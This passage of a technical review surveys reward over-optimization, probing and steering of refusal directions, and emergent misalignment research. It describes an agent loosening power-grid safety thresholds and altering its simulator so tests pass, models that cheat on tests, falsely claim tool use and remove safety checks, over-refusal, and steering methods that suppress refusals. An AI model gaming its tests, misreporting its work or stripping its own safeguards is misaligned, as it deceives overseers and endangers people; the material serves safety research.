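The correlation doesn't show when the proxy will start to fail, either. Based on their power-law results, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. By this rule, keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. For the glitch example, the rule gives a minimum of about 32 percent, which is far too cautious, since quality was still rising when only the top 1 percent was kept.

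### Over-optimization curves for reward models

By 2022 researchers had often seen reward scores rise while quality fell, but human ratings were too expensive for them to measure the effect carefully. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, usually on 90,000 of them. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

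They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured how far each method had moved the model by d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. With A and B as fitted constants, the gold scores followed these curves:

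Best-of-n: R(d) = d(A − B·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(A − B·ln d)

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to zero at d = A/B, so optimizing twice as far as the peak removes the whole gain. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(A/B − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

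"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the eventual decline, and so most of B, to extremal Goodhart. B was smaller for larger proxy reward models. The paper treats causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart. For example, informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. The paper predicts that this would look like regressional Goodhart in its data, so the curves can't be used to distinguish a noisy reward model from one that rewards a correlate.

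The experiment also leaves out of its curves any error from a gap between people's ratings and what they really want, because it treats the gold model as correct by definition.

### Newer evidence from training and selection

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimization in reinforcement learning, best-of-n, and direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. But an imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to over-optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so selecting harder on it does no harm. The danger comes from errors that are larger on the outputs that optimization favours.

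In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that, as n grows in best-of-n, any bounded true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. But the glitch example changes direction twice, even if we cap G at some large value. Its mean G is about 2.3 at n = 100, 0.9 at n = 3,000 and 1.5 at n = 10,000. The theorem therefore seems to need a further condition, such as quality changing direction at most once as the score rises. Without one, a developer who has found a peak can't assume that it is the only one.

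Another question is how much pressure a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If developers have N comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

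σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pN)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this ceiling. Doubling the data raises the useful limit on K by only about 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best gold score closely followed the square root of ln N (R² = 0.992). A linear function of ln N fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990), so the data support slow growth more firmly than this exact formula. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of samples that imitates reinforcement learning, without training the language model or using human ratings. The assumption of normal rewards also rules out heavy tails, where limits on KL are least reliable.

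Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured safety directly in robot simulations. A control model proposed N possible actions, and a verifier predicted the result of each and picked the best. The researchers added errors to the verifier, for example by making it misjudge where objects were. Raising N from 1 to 75 still reduced the share of episodes with a safety violation from 10.3 to 9.1 percent across 60 task settings. A perfect verifier reduced it to 4.5 percent.

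The average trend reverses in some tasks. In one group of human-safety tasks, raising N from 30 to 75 increased violations from 10 to 18 percent. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group because it showed the effect, and each figure comes from only 50 episodes, so the result doesn't show how common such reversals are. Their analysis of individual decisions is more convincing. When they had the verifier choose only among actions it predicted to be safe, the number of chosen actions that were in fact unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A larger search finds more unsafe actions that the verifier mistakes for safe ones, and a filter that relies on the same verifier can't remove them.

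### Should developers limit optimization?

Maier and colleagues argue that developers need a principled limit on optimization, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity. They reason that training never satisfies its objective perfectly, and the objective is itself only a proxy for what the developer wants, so there will always be some discrepancy ξ. Whether strong optimization does harm depends on the tail of ξ. Nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know this tail or predict when further optimization will start to do harm.

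The premise that the tail is unknown is hard to dispute. Maier and colleagues go further and call the strong regime a plausible default, because the discrepancy can grow in any of the many ways the proxy leaves unconstrained. That is a judgement, since the theorems they rely on cover only particular distributions. Their argument also makes the limit they want difficult to set, because if developers can't locate the breaking point in advance, they don't know whether they have already passed it or how large a margin is enough.

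Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue from the amount of information an objective would need. They imagine an AI agent that maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. A capable agent could loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can forbid any one trick after spotting it, but there are too many to list in advance. The theorem puts a lower bound on the information about the designer's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

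bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D grows as the required level of safety rises above what an agent would achieve by optimizing an arbitrary objective. If the agent can bring about each outcome only one time in a million, the objective has to cover millions of alternatives.

This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The agent must optimize a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, and which outcomes it can reach must be unrelated to how good they are. The values of different outcomes must also be independent, so that learning that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether another is. Marklund and colleagues relax this last assumption by grouping outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the number can remain enormous. But real reward models generalize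 less neatly, and it isn't clear how much of the bound would still hold.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer provides, there is some proxy that, when optimized with a moderate level of pressure, does better than the best policy that uses no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. The result doesn't show how to find that proxy and level of pressure, or whether a good level exists for the proxy a developer already has.

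### When does a KL penalty help?

Reinforcement learning usually limits optimization pressure with a KL penalty of weight β. The optimal model under this penalty multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(M/β), where M is the output's score, and then rescales. Probability therefore shifts toward higher-scoring outputs gradually instead of all at once.

This makes a large difference in the glitch example. With β = 1, the mean of G is 1 and the KL divergence is about 6.9. Keeping only the top 0.1 percent of answers gives the same divergence, since ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, but a mean G of 0. Lowering β never reduces G here, because the glitch affects good and bad answers equally often. But a mean G of 1 is still well below the 3.7 or so that a perfect proxy would give at that divergence.

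Suppose instead that the glitch affects only terrible answers, all with G = −3. With β = 2, the mean of G is 0.40, so the penalty has kept optimization in the useful range. With β = 1, it is −0.60, which is worse than with no optimization. The proxy score is higher with β = 1, so only measuring G would reveal the problem.

The KL penalty can fail altogether when the discrepancy between the proxy and the true reward is heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi report a result by Kwa and colleagues that, in this case, there are always models with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a low KL penalty and a low true reward. Suppose one output in a billion has a proxy reward of a million. A model that produces such outputs one time in a thousand raises its average proxy reward by about 1,000, at a KL divergence of only about 0.013. Average quality may hardly change, because the other 999 outputs in a thousand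 stay the same, but one in a thousand is far too many if those outputs help someone build a weapon.

Early stopping has much the same strengths and weaknesses. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, and adding a KL penalty affected the score in the same way as stopping early. They cautioned that this might depend on their training settings. They also warned against using KL to compare different methods, since a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot.

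Both limits only delay the failure if developers keep optimizing against the same proxy. This can happen without anyone lowering β. If each new round of training measures KL from the latest model, the penalty restarts at zero while the total distance from the original model keeps growing.

Collecting new ratings and retraining the reward model between rounds can reduce over-optimization, because this trains the proxy on the outputs that the model now produces. Gao and colleagues calculate that if the constants A and B stay the same and distances add up across rounds, dividing a distance d into k such rounds raises the final gold score by B·d·ln k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The 2026 survey also reports that retraining slows over-optimization but that the gains shrink over successive rounds.

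Developers can also choose the limit by measuring the target. Khalaf and colleagues score a sample of outputs with both the proxy and the true reward, then use the results to calculate the best n, or how strongly to favour high scores. Khattar and colleagues tried several strengths of softer selection on their robots. When the verifier underestimated how strongly the arm would respond, the best setting reduced violations from 7.8 to 5.2 percent, but no single setting was best for every kind of error. This calibration can work when developers can check the target on a sample, as they can with many programming tasks. But a sample will probably contain no examples of a very rare failure, and the calculation will then overestimate how safe the proxy is.

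## Does a direction that predicts refusal or another behaviour also control it?

When developers steer a model, they usually choose a direction because it predicts the behaviour they want to change. Researchers can test whether the direction also controls that behaviour by adding or removing it and looking at what the model writes. This requires access to the model's activations, so most of these experiments use open models with under 10 billion parameters. Larger commercial models may behave differently.

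### Why a probe can read what a model doesn't use

A network carries a lot of information that has no effect on a given answer. When a model adds 17 and 25, for example, a probe may be able to detect from its activations whether the question was in capital letters, but changing that information wouldn't change the model's answer.

Even if the model does use a concept, the direction that best predicts the concept may be useless for steering. Suppose that activations have only two coordinates:

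h₁ = c + n

h₂ = n

Here c is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and n is unrelated variation, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The model refuses whenever h₁ + h₂ is positive. Since h₁ − h₂ = c, a probe with weights (1, −1) labels every request correctly. But adding a multiple of (1, −1) to the activations raises h₁ and lowers h₂ by the same amount, so h₁ + h₂ and the model's decision don't change. The difference of means between harmful and harmless requests is (2, 0). A probe using this direction is right only 69 percent of the time because h₁ contains the noise n, but adding the direction to the activations makes the model refuse more.

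The first probe predicts well because it uses h₂ to cancel the noise in h₁. Cancelling that noise makes the concept easier to read but does not help change the model's decision. The example also shows that a model can represent harmfulness perfectly and still act on it badly, since this one refuses only 60 percent of harmful requests and also refuses 40 percent of harmless ones.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, call this gap the "predict/control discrepancy", a term they take from Wattenberg and Viégas. When they tried to make four language models write about simple topics, probes did worse than methods that translate activations into words from the model's vocabulary. They suspected the probes had learned spurious correlations.

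If adding a direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, we also can't safely conclude that the model doesn't use the associated concept. It may use the concept through another direction or at another layer.

### Directions that predict better than they steer

Chatbots get instructions from a system prompt, which the developer writes, and from the user's messages. If the two conflict, the chatbot should normally follow the system prompt. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in plain prose or in JSON (a data format), and put one instruction from each pair in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, followed the system prompt in only 10 percent of these conflicts.

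Its activations still predicted which instruction it was about to follow. The best of three kinds of probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) of 97 percent. A classifier that used only information about which instructions were in conflict and how the prompts phrased them reached 80 percent. The three probes also pointed in quite different directions. Their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.02 to 0.30, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles.

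The researchers then steered the model on four of the conflicts. Without steering, it followed the system prompt in 13.2 percent of its coherent answers. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this to only 15.6 percent, and also caused refusals and repetition. Training a separate probe on each of the four conflicts and adding their average worked better, raising the rate to 53.0 percent. At a somewhat lower strength, the average reached 39.5 percent, while the individual probes reached between 11 and 26 percent. This is plausibly because each probe picks up details of its own conflict along with a signal common to all four, and averaging cancels some of the details.

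Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested the average on the same four conflicts they used to build it, so we don't know whether it would work on the other 37. Each conflict has two versions, depending on which instruction goes in the system prompt, and even on these four conflicts the average had almost no effect in two of the eight versions. The experiment also shows why text quality matters. At one setting of another probe, 27.6 percent of answers seemed to obey the system prompt, but 98.3 percent of all answers were repetition loops.

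Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, a concept from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risks after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled. Using 756 pairs of prompts, Walsh and Barkett found a direction in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, that separated settled outcomes from paper ones, including in new prompts.

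The direction correlated with how much the model would bet mainly because features of the prompt affected both the activations and the bets. Without controls for those features, an increase of one standard deviation along the direction went with a bet about 84 Swiss francs larger. Once the researchers controlled for how they had built the prompts, including the topic and the size of the gain or loss, the difference fell to about 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant.

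Steering gave the result we would expect from this. The median change in bets was zero at every strength, and the mean bet rose slightly whether the researchers steered towards settled outcomes or towards paper ones. But when they asked the model directly whether an outcome was settled, steering with a close variant of the direction raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0 to 19.8 percent. Steering along the direction may therefore be a poor way to change the concept itself, in which case we can't learn much from the experiment about whether the concept affects bets.

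Correctness is another property that a probe can partly predict. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of a 2.6-billion-parameter model's reasoning about logic questions, before the model had stated any answer. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, the probe scored the correct one higher 75.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent for the model's confidence in its own tokens. Question difficulty probably explains some of this result. But when both answers were to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74 percent of cases, across 73 pairs.

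Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction that would make answers correct more often, and none gave a consistent gain. They included a probe's weights, the difference of means between successful and unsuccessful answers, and three small add-on networks trained for the purpose. One of the trained networks raised the reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it was no better than a random direction of the same size. These tests were small, and the directions came from older probes than the one that read the first 48 tokens, so the tests could have missed a modest effect.

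A probe can measure a property well even if it can't be used to steer the model. When Kirin kept only the 70 percent of answers that a similar probe scored highest, 92.6 percent of them were correct, compared with 88.4 percent when answers were ranked by surface features such as length and token confidence.

### Output language, a direction that does control

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) found directions that separate one language from another and tested whether they change the language a model writes in. The experiments covered seven models from four families, with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters, and about 1.32 million generated texts.

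Steering changed the output language in every family. In one 2-billion-parameter model that was writing English, adding the Chinese direction made 99.4 percent of the characters Chinese. Adding a random direction of the same size made only 2.7 percent Chinese. This comparison is needed because any large change to the activations can disrupt a model, which may change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to the concept. Removing the direction had an effect only at some layers. When the same model was writing Chinese, removing the direction at the last layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 89 to 18 percent, but removing it at early and middle layers changed little.

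Output language may be easier to steer than correctness because the model has to represent which language it is writing in to choose each word. A correct answer depends on many separate steps, and it's hard to see how adding one fixed direction could produce them all.

Even here, stronger steering did damage. Srivastav gave the same model 200 easy science questions:

| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese | Answers in a valid format | Correct answers |
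|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Instruction to use Chinese | 70.5% | 99% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98% | 87% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With moderate steering, most of the loss came from badly formatted answers, and 92.5 percent of the valid answers were correct. Strong steering produced a perfect score on the proxy but no usable answers. In the models that Srivastav swept in full, strong steering in the late layers always led to some kind of failure, usually starting in the last quarter of the network.

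### The single refusal direction

Early work on refusal also seemed to find a direction that controls the behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues that began this line of work. Arditi and colleagues contrasted a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests to get one direction. Removing it made the model refuse harmful requests less often, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones. They concluded that a single direction mediates refusal.

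The experiment is good evidence that the direction affects refusal, since it tested both adding and removing the direction. But the direction may also represent things other than refusal, and refusal may have other causes. More refusals help only if the model refuses the right requests.

To find out how general the refusal direction is, Joad and colleagues collected 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline for different reasons. Some prompts asked for hate speech or help with crimes, some were too incomplete to answer, and others treated the model as a human being. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions found from these sets typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

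They steered three models with each direction on 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless. They had chosen the prompts so that each model, without steering, declined exactly half of each kind. With strong steering along most of the directions, the models declined nearly all the prompts of both kinds. Accuracy therefore stayed close to the initial 50 percent, between 47.5 and 53.5 percent for every direction and model. Anyone who counted only refusals of harmful prompts would have seen them rise from 50 to almost 100 percent and concluded that the model had become safer.

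Changing the direction mostly changed how the model declined. The direction derived from prompts that treated the model as human led it to stress that it wasn't human. The direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and several others produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers. All the directions are bound to look alike at strengths that make a model refuse nearly everything, but Joad and colleagues report much the same trade-off at weaker settings.

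Removing directions revealed more of a difference between kinds of refusal. Without the direction for unsafe requests, the models seldom refused on safety grounds, but they still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the prompts that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A single direction therefore has a large effect on refusal but doesn't account for all of it.

### Why steering doesn't isolate over-refusal

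Over-refusal is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For instance, a model might decline to judge the sentiment of a violent sentence. Developers want to remove these refusals but keep refusals of harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) measures what happens to both kinds in Llama-3.1-8B.

Removing the shared refusal direction reduced over-refusals from 55 to 25 percent, but it reduced refusals of harmful requests even more, from 65 to 20 percent. A second method, which adjusted the steering to the task, eliminated over-refusals in this test, but refusals of harmful requests still fell to 30 percent, so a developer concerned with safety couldn't accept either result.

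Maskey and colleagues attribute this to the position of over-refused requests in activation space. These requests sit close to other requests for the same task, such as translation, and the direction that separates them from answered requests differs from task to task. The average over-refusal direction overlaps only partly with the shared refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.41. The explanation is reasonable, but the data include only 48 over-refusals, all from two tasks, and the researchers ran each evaluation only once.

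In the same study, a probe could distinguish over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests almost perfectly at the first layer, before the network had done much computation. The two kinds of request came from different datasets with different wording, and the researchers suspect that the probe was picking up on the difference in wording.

### Representing harm without refusing

The difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a direction that could represent harmfulness, refusal or both. Maskey and colleagues cite *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) as showing that models represent the two in separable ways. If so, a model could recognize that a request is harmful and answer it anyway.

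Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, looked for this in languages with little text on the web. They gave three models harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9 percent in languages with very little, such as Swahili and Khmer. In the languages with very little text, the models refused 9.8 percent of harmless requests, so their refusals still depended to some extent on whether a request was harmful.

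The models may not recognize harmful requests in Swahili, or they may recognize them but not refuse. To separate these explanations, the researchers took a harmfulness direction from the ten languages with the most text and applied it to the rest. It still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, often very well, even in languages where a model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful ones. But harmful requests in the low-resource languages scored lower along the direction, so fewer of them reached the range where the model usually refuses. Adding the direction restored many of the refusals, though these languages needed a larger amount.

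Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's activations and adjusted its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. They added the refusal direction when the classifier labelled a request harmful and removed it otherwise. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8 to 12.7 percent. The gap between the two rates, which measures how selectively the model refuses, grew from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

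With the same examples, two existing steering methods failed to widen the gap between refusals of harmful and harmless requests. The first left the gap at 33.6 points. The second raised refusals of harmful requests to about 60 percent and of harmless ones to 52.8 percent, which shrank the gap to 6.8 points. The new method could also backfire. When the researchers set the threshold for Llama without any examples from the target language, the average gap fell from 26.6 to 19.0 points. The direction hadn't changed, so the cause was a threshold that didn't suit the new languages.

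The models answered some requests that the classifier had correctly labelled harmful, even after the researchers added the direction. These made up 68 percent of the remaining failures in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, but only 6 percent in Gemma-2-9B. So in Qwen, recognizing harm and strengthening that signal was often not enough to cause a refusal.

### Persona and refusal as a mediation test

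A model's persona, the character it enacts, could affect whether it refuses after recognizing harm. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested this with a "compliant" persona. They contrasted the model's activations under instructions to give complete, direct answers with those under instructions to be evasive or refuse. They then measured how often Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B refused 313 harmful prompts.

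In a mediation test, researchers introduce a cause, observe its effect, and then block the suspected mediator to see whether the effect disappears. Zhong and Li used steering towards the compliant persona as the cause. The suspected mediator was the activations' component along the persona direction, which they blocked by removing it, an operation called projecting out the direction.

| Intervention | Refusals, Llama | Refusals, Qwen |
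|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona steering | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona steering, direction projected out at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona steering, direction projected out two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona steering, direction projected out four layers later | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona steering, random direction projected out two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

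The most striking result is Llama's recovery from 1.6 to 96.8 percent, but it follows largely from how the test works. At that layer, the researchers added the persona direction v to the activations and then immediately removed everything along it. With v̂ for the vector of length 1 in the same direction,

(h + αv) − ((h + αv) · v̂)v̂ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

The steering strength α does not appear on the right-hand side, so steering and then projecting out at the same layer leaves exactly the same activations as projecting out alone. The 96.8 percent is therefore Llama's refusal rate without steering when this component is removed at that layer. Llama normally refuses 97.4 percent of these prompts, so its ordinary refusals hardly depend on the component.

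Projecting out the persona direction two layers after steering is a more informative test, because the layers in between have already processed the steered activations and the projection no longer just undoes the addition. Refusals in Llama still recovered to 85.9 percent, which means most of the suppression depends on what later layers do with the persona direction. When the projection came four layers after steering, refusals recovered to only 49.8 percent, probably because much of the effect had spread into other parts of the activations.

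Zhong and Li projected out a random direction only at the later layer, so the fair comparison is between 85.9 percent and 1.6 percent. A random direction is also a weak control, because Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions and removing one at random changes them very little. Another persona's direction would have been a harder test.

The direction probably captures refusing itself as well as a general character, since the contrasting instructions told the model to refuse. Steering with it might therefore work by directly cancelling refusal. Zhong and Li argue that it can't, because the direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in Llama, but a long vector can cancel a short one even if they overlap only slightly. Adding a vector of length 10 at this angle would reduce the component along the refusal direction by 1.8, which may or may not be enough.

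The fall in refusals also exaggerates the rise in harmful help. At least one of two automatic judges found harmful content in 42 percent of Llama's steered answers. Another 56 percent were neither refusals nor harmful, and were typically incoherent or off-topic. Another condition combined persona steering with the refusal direction, added at an earlier layer. A keyword search found refusals in only 2.6 percent of these answers, but a separate score for useful harmful information, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from 0.61 to 0.01. One of the judges still marked almost all these answers as unsafe. Because the measures disagree this much, we can't conclude from the refusal count that adding the direction early failed to improve safety.

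The study shows that a change in the later layers can stop a model from refusing, which fits the finding in low-resource languages that a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. It doesn't show that persona normally decides whether these models refuse. Researchers could test that by changing the persona with ordinary prompts instead of steering, then checking whether projecting out the direction restores refusal.

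### Off-target effects of steering

A direction that controls its target may also change other behaviours, particularly if it works through something broad, such as a persona. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured this in *STEERINGSAFETY* with 17 datasets covering seven areas, including harmfulness, hallucination, bias and reasoning. They applied five steering methods to three open models, each time trying to change behaviour in one area and measuring the effects on the others.

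They summarize the off-target effects in one number, which they call entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without)²)

The average covers all the datasets outside the target area. Squaring the changes keeps gains from cancelling losses. If one score rises by 10 points, another falls by 10 and two stay the same, the average change is zero but the entanglement is about 7. The measure treats improvements and declines alike, so a high value means steering had broad effects, which may or may not be harmful.

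Reasoning was the most stable area, with an average entanglement below 2 percent. The largest effects were on moral and political judgement and on social behaviour, which includes agreeing uncritically with users and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Some measures of social behaviour worsened by up to 76 percent. A developer who tests a steered model only on reasoning questions could therefore miss the largest side effects.

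Many of the effects differed between models. Steering that made models answer harmful requests worsened their social behaviour consistently. It also made Llama-3.1-8B much more openly biased and worse at moral questions, but hardly changed either in Qwen-2.5-7B. Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma-2-2B's political opinions to the left and Llama's to the right. The harmfulness experiments all steered models towards answering, so they didn't measure the side effects of steering towards refusal.

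Steering sometimes made the target behaviour itself worse. Siu and colleagues divide each method's improvement on the target by its entanglement, which can't be negative, so a negative ratio means the target got worse. Four of the five methods had negative ratios when used to steer Gemma-2-2B against hallucination.

Limiting how far steering changes the model helps somewhat. By default, the researchers used KL divergence on ordinary requests to screen out directions that changed the model too much. Without this check, entanglement usually increased and often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which acts only on prompts that resemble the target. Compared with unchecked steering, this reduced side effects while keeping most of the benefit for harmfulness and hallucination. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions looked too much like ordinary requests.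 Conditional steering also didn't always prevent serious side effects. When the researchers used it in Llama to make answers more faithful to the text in the prompt, the model became more openly biased and began to answer some harmful requests.

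## Does changing a model's persona change many behaviours at once?

When Siu and colleagues steered models to change one behaviour, several others often changed as well. One possible explanation is that the persona the model enacts causes all of them. If a model writes sabotaged code, gives dangerous advice and flatters users because it is playing an unpleasant character, then changing the character should change all three. A developer could then improve many behaviours with one intervention, or accidentally make them all worse.

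*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this hypothesis in detail. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, because this helps it predict text. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which answers users. To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give the answer in that example, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. For instance, after researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it gave 38 as the number of US states. The only link between the two is that a nineteenth-century writer might have written both. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the hypothesis explains.

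### Emergent misalignment

The main evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault makes it misbehave broadly. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that the model then expressed anti-human views, recommended violence and gave deceptive advice when asked about other subjects. They report such answers on 50 percent of evaluation questions, compared with 0 percent for controls trained on secure code. Rates vary a lot with the model, the questions and the grading, so figures from different studies aren't comparable.

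*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and tested each copy on 44 questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

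Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the correct answers didn't, so fine-tuning alone can't be the cause. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy of the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned, which suggests that fine-tuning didn't simply undo the model's safety training.

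Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. It became misaligned too, although its training provided only a score and no malicious text to copy. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to taking on another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

Other narrow faults spread less widely. Copies of GPT-4o and o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tests showed 0 percent misalignment on the main test. But they more often claimed to have used tools they didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of a task. A developer who ran only the main test would have missed both changes. Training on flawed answers written by people caused less than 1 percent misalignment unless the model also became incoherent, so the artificial datasets may exaggerate the risk from ordinary mistakes in training data.

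### Raising and lowering a persona feature

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as combinations of a few features. Theirs had 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They selected 1,000 features that became more active on the test questions after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment with no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent.

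The most effective feature is especially active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the toxic persona feature. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The researchers chose it for its effect on the test questions, so they probably overestimated its strength somewhat. But it worked in models fine-tuned on different subjects, which chance alone would not easily explain.

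However, the toxic persona feature doesn't control every bad behaviour. Steering with it made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did. Models trained on different datasets also misbehaved in different ways, and none of them behaved just like a model steered with a single feature. These results suggest several shared causes, each affecting some of the behaviours.

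The feature may be more useful as a warning. It became more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. The score first rose when 25 percent of the health advice, or 75 percent of the code, was bad.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components in three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, which they had trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They examined attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. For each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies.

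They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads in the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The shared heads could also partly or fully substitute for one another when the researchers moved their outputs between copies. The experiment tested only nine prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain. In the medical model, most of the misalignment remained after the replacement, so other components must contribute to it.

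### Why a narrow fault might change the persona

A model trained on insecure code could fit the training data equally well by learning only to write insecure code or by adopting a malicious persona. The proposed explanation for why models don't learn the narrow behaviour is that a persona direction already exists, and moving along it is an easier way to fit the data. Beckmann and Butlin note that some kinds of fine-tuning can effectively add a fixed vector to the activations. If that vector lies along a persona direction, the fine-tuning is equivalent to steering.

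A small example shows why gradient descent, the usual training procedure, might prefer this route. Let p be a change along the persona direction and c a change that affects only code. Suppose that they change the model's behaviour as follows:

increase in insecure code = 3p + c

increase in other bad behaviour = 3p

Training needs to raise the first quantity by 10. Gradient descent changes p and c in proportion to their effect on the training error, so p moves three times as fast as c. Starting from zero, training stops at p = 3 and c = 1, and other bad behaviour has risen by 9. The narrow solution, p = 0 and c = 10, fits equally well but is about three times as far from the starting point. This result depends on the persona having the larger effect on the training examples, which is plausible if pretraining has already linked it to many kinds of behaviour.

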